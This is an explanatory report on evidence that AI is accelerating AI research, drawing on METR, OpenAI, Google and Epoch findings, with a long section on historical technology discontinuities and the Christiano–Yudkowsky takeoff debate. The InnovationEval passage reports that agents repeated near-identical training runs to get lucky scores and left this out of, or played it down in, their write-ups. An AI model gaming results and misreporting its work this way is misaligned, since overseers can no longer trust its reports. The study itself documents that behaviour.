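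Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the evaluators disclose that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can examine one main line of evidence and have to trust METR on the rest.

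The public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's unreleased models. METR found that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period is a demanding baseline because it begins at about the time the public index started to rise faster in 2024.

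The interval covers only the statistical error within one method. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but according to Bot Mutiny, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Models also score near the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest and most important points on the index the least precise.

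When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Catching up with rivals could also raise a company's ratio. Suppose the best models in the industry improve by 14 points a year, and a company that had stayed 5 points behind them catches up over the next year. Its models improve by 19 points that year, 1.4 times the old rate, although the industry has not sped up.

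The public index gives some evidence of a real change. Between early March and November 2026, it rose roughly 1.7 times as fast as its earlier trend. That figure probably exaggerates the change, because the period begins just before an unusually large jump and ends with a new record.

### One step or a faster pace?

The large step was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. It brought more than eight months of progress in about two months, putting the company about six months ahead of its earlier trend. The first reasoning models, in 2024, brought a gain of about the same size.

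A step of that size could account for much of METR's result. If a company gains six extra months of progress once and otherwise continues at its old pace, it makes eighteen months of progress that year. Its average pace looks 1.5 times as fast, but the effect disappears from the next year's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. He rejects this reading because including unreleased models raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. But these models are recent, and a few months of data can't settle whether the higher pace will last.

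In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several causes for the step, including a one-off increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR, which saw the internal compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its access to those figures makes this strong evidence against that explanation. Todd also thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

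### How much of the change comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means AI added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is potentially the most important finding, since a shortage of experimental compute is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to stay weak. It is also the hardest to assess because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding covers only the next year, and constraints could still emerge as AI takes over more of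 the work.

The evaluators had little reason to want this result. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The one possible conflict of interest was a job offer from Anthropic, which a team member received and declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

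Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace, and in August it said that AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the August statement with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

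The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically significant, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when automation is a plausible cause and the pace is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

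### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her argument begins with effective compute, A × T. Researchers who work faster can speed up only the growth of algorithmic efficiency (A). If training compute (T) keeps growing as before, A has to make up the whole difference, so its growth must rise by this factor when overall progress doubles:

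factor = 2 + (growth of T / earlier growth of A)

Both growth rates are in natural-log units. The factor is 3 if A and T used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if A grew twice as fast as T. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The older estimates, in which A grew 3-fold and T grew 4.5-fold each year, would give a factor of 3.4.

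Researchers also need experimental compute, which Cotra assumes is as important as labour, with a σ of 1 between the two. Research effort is then proportional to the square root of labour. For A to grow two to three times as fast, labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine.

The last step accounts for faster progress using up the easier ideas sooner. A fourfold speed-up doubles the pace at first but will not keep it doubled. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI must supply the extra labour. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, keeping the pace doubled may require a speed-up of about tenfold.

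Her tenfold estimate is equivalent to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times faster. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would duplicate each other's work and spend much of their time coordinating.

### How sensitive the tenfold figure is

The depletion of ideas has a very large effect on this calculation. Suppose that A tripled each year before the speed-up and that λ = 1 in Jones's equation, so that research effort speeds up progress in direct proportion. If A now grows k times as fast, then after t years the required labour is:

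labour speed-up = k² × 3^(2(k − 1)t/r)

Here r is the returns to research. The exponent grows with time because each month at the faster pace raises A further above its old path, and new ideas are harder to find when A is higher.

| Growth of A compared with before (k) | Labour speed-up at the start | After six months, r = 2 | After six months, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 |
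| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Cotra's figure is towards the low end. If r is 1, the best-supported value, ten times as much labour is roughly enough to double the growth of A but far too little to triple it. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to an 81-fold speed-up. If METR's estimate of the pace is right, either r is higher than 1 or something besides AI labour also changed.

Extra experimental compute is an obvious candidate. If Anthropic had twice as much as it would have had on its earlier path, every labour figure in the table would halve. METR's confident statement is about training compute, and a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its training runs.

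The starting range of 4–9 assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as Greenblatt has suggested, the range falls to about 3.5–7.4. If labour has a weight of a third, in line with AI companies' spending, the range rises to 8–27. If σ is 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so AI could hardly have produced the acceleration. If METR is right to attribute the acceleration to AI, that is evidence against a bottleneck this severe.

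A smaller acceleration requires a much smaller increase in labour. If the ratio is 1.4, the figure for all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, A has to grow only about 1.7 times as fast as before. That requires roughly three times the labour at the start and six times after half a year at r = 1. The tenfold estimate is a reasonable guess within a range from about 3 to more than 80, and most of that range comes from assumptions no one has measured.

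Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace won't necessarily sustain itself, and more staff and hardware also contributed to Anthropic's progress in 2026.

### What staff say and how much code they write

Cotra's estimate agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's employees, who now estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold. Even the fourfold median in the company's March 2026 survey met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The essay describes a speed-up of that kind as very unlikely.

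METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gave further reason for doubt, because open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

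That trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but it can't be used to correct the 12-fold figure, because some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff use constantly. It may matter more now that people who are asked how much their output has grown are likely to count work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

Counting code avoids relying on memory. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025. It adds that this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out how much research such an increase in code implies. If M is the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, the simplest model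 gives:

researcher speed-up = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8

This calculation assumes that coding took half of researchers' time and that AI did nothing for the other half. It also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, at 1, though other values of σ hardly change the answer.

| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
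| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to other research, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed produces the same amount of code. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

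Kwa's result is less robust to doubts about the value of the code. In METR's trial, developers with access to AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code for similar work, though with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, reduces the estimate to about two. Researchers may also write programs of little value because AI makes writing them easy and enjoyable. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

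Part of the gap between 2.5 and 10 may be real change, because the code figures are from spring 2026 and Anthropic had better models by the autumn. Kwa's estimate also leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis. Adding a modest 1.3-fold gain on such work would raise his simplest figure from 2.8 to 3.2, still far below 10.

Greenblatt's estimate fits METR's lower figure better. Under his weights, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If better methods previously accounted for half of all progress, overall progress rises to about 1.4 times its old pace. METR found the same ratio across all developers, though the agreement could be a coincidence because the two calculations use different companies and dates.

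### What agents can finish alone

OpenAI has measured how often AI agents complete real research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as those measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

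OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where agents succeed and fail. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents complete tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

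The odds of success became 2.9 times as high on the shorter tasks and 3.6 times as high on the longer ones. The true improvement may be larger, since researchers probably hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. But even in October, agents failed or needed help on most tasks in both groups.

Success also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. The median researcher uses $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's true cost is presumably lower, but spending on this scale makes it plausible that running AI systems takes a substantial share of the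 research budget. That share is one of the quantities needed to judge how strong the feedback loop is.

These success rates seem low beside METR's latest time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents succeed less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a task inside a company may depend on unwritten knowledge of the company's code and on judging whether the result is good enough.

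According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 1.9 times the pace of the seven-month doublings that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, but only 1.2 times the pace of the 131-day doublings that Tadepalli used for the period since 2023. If each doubling is still worth five ECI points, the current pace equals about 17 points a year, modestly above the long-standing 14. The time-horizon data therefore confirm that progress is fast but are weaker evidence that its pace has recently doubled.

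### Can AI discover a new method?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a whole research project, beyond writing code and watching training runs, and discover a better way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test whose target is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human discovery in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on this method and had to devise a new one that would beat a strong baseline. The test compared their gains with those of the human method.

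Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. In the same amount of time, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

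Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score, and their records show that they recognised the problem. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A researcher would have to check all such work carefully, which would use up some of the time the agents are supposed to save.

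Newer models did not solve the task either, although they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents struggled to make a known idea work, so a lack of ideas was not their only difficulty.

Two models' attempts at a single discovery cannot establish how often AI would make others. But the result is compatible with METR's assessment, which also concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such work. InnovationEval measures whether AI can replace researchers, while METR tried to measure how much faster researchers and AI progress together. An agent that fails to invent a training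 method can still save its user days of coding, which may help the user find the method sooner.

### Why companies report different results

Google's account of its own research is harder to reconcile with METR's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work, but that people remain involved.

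Both companies could be right about themselves. Anthropic may have better research agents, or it may have been catching up with its rivals during the period METR studied. "Significant" is also vague. A company whose progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 might reasonably call that insignificant, yet METR would not be surprised if the same figure were correct for Anthropic.

The cause is still disputed. Google also has frontier models and many researchers to use them, so if AI assistance alone could nearly double a company's rate of progress, Google should be seeing much of that effect. Google's finding makes the lower half of METR's range more likely and gives reason to doubt that AI accounts for as much as 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. It does not refute METR's conclusion, because the evaluators saw internal evidence at Anthropic that no one has published for either company.

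An August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes* looks for an effect of language models in public records of discoveries made outside the companies, in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records measure how useful AI is, which can change even when AI itself does not. If developers stopped improving their models, discoveries could still speed up for years as more researchers learned to use the existing ones. Faster discovery would be important in its own right, but it would not show that AI was improving faster.

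A fairer comparison between companies would use the same benchmarks and baseline period, and would include unreleased models. Each company would also have to disclose how much its experimental compute had grown, so that outsiders could separate the effect of AI labour from that of more chips. Anthropic gave METR much of this information privately, but nobody else can repeat the calculation from the published figures.

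## How often other technologies jumped, and whether general AI would differ

AI companies have only a few years of data on their own progress, but records for some other technologies go back centuries. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts searched such records for past jumps to judge how likely one is in AI. The group kept adding cases until 2020 and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

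### Counting a jump in years

The size of a jump is the number of years by which the new level arrived ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years.

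The researchers usually assumed that earlier progress had followed a straight line or a steady exponential curve. They recorded every jump equal to more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust only if it clearly broke with the earlier trend, because a new point can easily fall off a trend line drawn through sparse or erratic data.

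The study found 88 jumps of more than 10 years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since some events caused jumps in more than one trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
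| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit mass | about 7,000 |
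| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### What base rate the data can support

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The share for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps. Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs, and offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they covered only part of the history of some trends, but this error is smaller.

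On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 2% over twenty years. Long ancient records lower that average. Seven of the 14 jumps happened in the 20th century, when the 38 trends provide at most 3,800 years of data, so the rate for that century was at least 0.18% a year, or nearly 4% over twenty years. But four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the data contain fewer than ten independent cases. For a technology picked at random, the chance of a jump worth a century of progress within two decades is probably a few per cent at most.

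This rate is hard to apply to AI, because measuring jumps in years of past progress makes them look larger when the trend is slow. When a technology improves fourfold in a thousand years, almost any breakthrough equals centuries of progress. Algorithmic efficiency in AI has roughly tripled every year, so a 100-year jump would multiply it by a 48-digit number, which no discovery could do. Even a 10-year jump would multiply efficiency by 59,000. A three-year jump, a 27-fold gain, would be a major event in AI, but the researchers would not have recorded it.

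Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend, but the best chess program of 2008 was four years ahead, and AlexNet's gain in image recognition in 2012 was about as large. The historical record is good evidence against enormous jumps in AI, but only weak evidence about jumps of a few years.

Jumps were also more common in the 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that came closer to the main purpose of a product had a large jump. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. That would favour smooth progress in general AI capability,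 on which companies spend heavily. But only three of the 38 trends measure overall value for money, which is the hardest to reconstruct from old records.

### Four jumps and what followed

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years on other plausible readings of the trend.

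Nuclear weapons were such a large jump mainly because they used a new principle, and nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, adds that a weak first version was hardly possible, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the force of only 10 tons of TNT, though it is unclear whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make in 1945. Spending was also unusually large, at $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars. The money probably brought the bomb sooner, but physics determined how far it would surpass TNT.

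The nuclear bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. Explosive power equal to a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 from a nuclear bomb, or $111,000 including development, compared with about $10,400 from TNT. This comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. After 1945, explosive power per unit mass kept rising much faster than it had before. According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the best weapons had 5 million times the power of TNT per unit mass by 1960, a further 1,100-fold gain in 15 years.

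Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1985, the record temperature rose from about 4 kelvin to less than 30, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything higher. Then two researchers switched from metal alloys to ceramics containing oxygen and reached 35 kelvin in 1986. A related material reached 93 kelvin the next year. At the old pace of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. The jump came from a new class of material and didn't require a project on the scale of the atomic bomb.

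AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the pace after the breakthrough as 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the earlier pace. However, most of the gain at normal pressure came within a few years, by 1993, when the record passed 130 kelvin. The record then stayed at 133 kelvin for 33 years, according to the blog essay *the ceiling*.

The Great Eastern, a British passenger steamship of 1858, had six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest ships and finds that it came about 400 years earlier than an exponential trend would predict. But the navy's ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in about 1869. The Great Eastern was only 11 years early on that curve, so the size of the jump depends almost entirely on which curve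 is used.

The ship had an innovative iron hull, but its size also seems to reflect poor business sense. Shipowners wanted profit and had neglected size because they had no good reason to maximise it. The first American venture took in $120,000, while the company had expected $700,000. Shipbuilding then returned to its earlier trend, and no one built a longer ship until 1899.

The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped in 1919 for yet another reason. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been improving gradually since 1903, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years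 ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of gradual gains in aircraft speed to the record all at once. Crossing speeds then rose much faster than they had with ships, from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress are common. Grace counts 15 trends that had them, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI might therefore signal faster progress to come. But the method exaggerates this link, because the researchers usually recognised a faster trend only at its third data point and measured the earlier points against the old, slower pace. For example, the 1987 superconductor was 140 years early by the old pace but only about nine years early by the new one.

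### Apes and humans

People who expect a jump at general AI often cite human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans build power stations and spacecraft. If a small biological change made such a large difference, a small change to an AI system might do the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not technology, and by that standard humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. A trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it, as ship size did when one company ignored the market. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that deliberate selection for human skills could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans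 but somewhat less capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this reply in a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some modest change in design must have brought competence in many new areas at once. Selection found that change without aiming for it, which suggests to him that such changes are a feature of intelligence itself. In his view, Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently and has given no reason to expect a smooth path.

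The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also finds that Christiano's influential reply has had too little scrutiny. One response, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, accepts that simple changes probably made our ancestors much better at accumulating culture. It focuses on whether human designers would overlook such changes. AI companies constantly try cheap modifications and profit from the ones that work, so they would probably find most useful simple changes while their systems were still weak. They could still miss one, just as most researchers neglected neural networks for decades.

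Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to individual intelligence. If so, the comparison is less worrying for AI, because language models have learned from humanity's accumulated writing from the start.

A related argument is that humans differ from other apes mainly in brain size, so more computing power should bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts answers that if it did, developers would already be using huge amounts of it. Developers have since increased training compute 4- to 5-fold a year, and each tenfold rise in effective compute has added roughly the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far there is no sign of a level of compute at which returns suddenly improve.

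### One missing idea

Intelligence might also depend on a single simple idea that nobody has found. Evolution seems to have produced human intelligence quickly, which is some reason to think the underlying principle is simple. Researchers could find such an idea in one step, and it could bring a large gain in capability.

AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps remain rare. Anyone who expects a large jump in general AI therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other simple inventions.

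Yudkowsky argues that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go even though, by his account, it added little to existing AI techniques. He also notes that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples show that the last idea can matter far more than its share of the total. But Yudkowsky picked them because they were abrupt, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

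The transformer gives a rough idea of how large a jump from one discovery could be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design had grown to about 352-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023. If researchers had discovered it only then, it would have added 23 to 38 ECI points almost at once, depending on the slope, or about two to three years of progress at the recent pace. They found it in 2017, so the gain arrived gradually as they bought more compute.

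An idea of similar value would cause a bigger jump the later someone found it, because today's developers have far more compute than those of 2017 and a new design could use all of it immediately. But they also have many more researchers looking for such ideas, which makes it less likely that one has gone unnoticed.

### The last missing component

The transatlantic flight suggests a third way for general AI to arrive abruptly. A system may need several components before it works at all, and each can improve for years without visible effect. An AI system might reason, write code and recall facts better than any person but be unable to learn a job over several months. Once developers added that ability, all its other strengths would become useful at the same time.

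AI Impacts discusses a version of this argument about self-driving cars. A car has to be safe in every situation before regulators allow it on the road, and by then it may notice cyclists far better than people do. Cyclists' safety could jump as these cars spread.

The usual argument against expecting a jump is that people supply whatever the machine lacks. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. Similarly, a programmer who checks an AI system's code can benefit from it long before it is reliable enough to work alone. But people can't use every strength of a machine. A driver can't use a computer's reaction time while steering, and an AI system that works a hundred times as fast as its supervisor still has to wait for approval. Removing the last human step could therefore increase speed greatly even if it did little to improve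 quality.

Extra spending to reach a threshold also tends to shrink the jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would see a jump in speed but hardly any in value for money. The cost of the first nuclear bombs fits this pattern.

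The argument holds only if developers know what is missing and find it expensive to supply. Neither was true on ARC-AGI-3, where simple changes to GPT-6 Astra's memory greatly raised its score. That was one test, and the missing component was small, but the result shows that a cheap addition can let a model use abilities it already has.

Some thresholds can be identified in advance. A long-range missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that anyone who compared the progress of rockets and planes could have predicted a jump in the speed of delivering weapons. AI forecasters have no known threshold like the 1,600 miles a plane had to cover, because nobody knows which abilities general AI still lacks or how much of each it needs.

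### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues more generally for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI is easier to build, so someone will probably build it first. That version would already transform the world, with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power. Christiano also argues that if a company can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a somewhat weaker one, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

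Christiano counts progress as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even gradual progress would be very fast by this definition, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but thinks it might come only hours earlier and achieve almost nothing. His example is the first nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny difference in design can therefore determine whether a pile of uranium is inert or powerful, and Yudkowsky expects the same of AI that improves itself. Grace points out that this analogy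 is about the start of a chain reaction, not the 7,000-year jump in the power of explosives.

Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would transform the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would help little if approval and manufacture still took months. He therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles. Christiano expects the intermediate systems to spread faster than today's, because companies would gain so much by using them.

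However, economic output is a poor way to settle the dispute. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that forecasters rely on it too much, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how steady progress could fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and grows at a constant rate, while the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling about two months before its first one-year doubling begins, so the change counts as gradual. If it grows fivefold instead, the one-year doubling begins about seven months before the four-year doubling is complete, so the change counts as abrupt.

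### What AI progress since then shows

Christiano's financial argument has held up well. Companies have sold a long series of imperfect models, their revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors have paid for much larger systems well before general AI. Broad capability has also risen without an enormous jump. The largest recent steps came with the first reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview, and each was smaller than a year of earlier progress.

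The record on self-improvement also favours Christiano so far. He predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, and Yudkowsky replied that the interval might be a month or even an hour. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete some several-hour research tasks unaided, but in October they still failed or needed help on most. AI has been a useful but limited research assistant for much longer than a month. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that people still direct the work, so the process he had in mind has not started.

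Progress on single tasks has been more abrupt. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), a later part of their debate, Yudkowsky discusses EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. He thought the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view of current AI, although two weeks earlier he had counted another result as slight evidence for Christiano. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 looks even more dramatic, but steady general progress can produce such a rise, so results on single tests are weak evidence for choosing between the two views.

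World output has not come close to growing by 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in about four years, although models now solve mathematics problems that take specialists days. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that very capable AI can have little effect on the economy. It fits Christiano's view equally well if the four-year doubling is still to come.

In 2021 Yudkowsky described language models as memorising shallow patterns from huge datasets, and thought that a deeper, human-like generality might arrive separately and all at once. Models have since learned to win unfamiliar games and carry out long programming tasks over several generations, each useful in its own right. This makes a single leap to generality less likely than it seemed in 2021, but does not rule one out, because Yudkowsky had allowed that weaker systems might "hang around for a few years" before the final step.

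## Forecasting when returns are not proportional

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend the recent trend. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 174 in November 2026 and has been rising by about 14 points a year, so at that rate it would reach 216 in late 2029. This method works while research inputs grow at their usual pace and keep bringing the usual gains, but fails if spending slows, if a new method changes what the spending buys, or if AI speeds up its own development.

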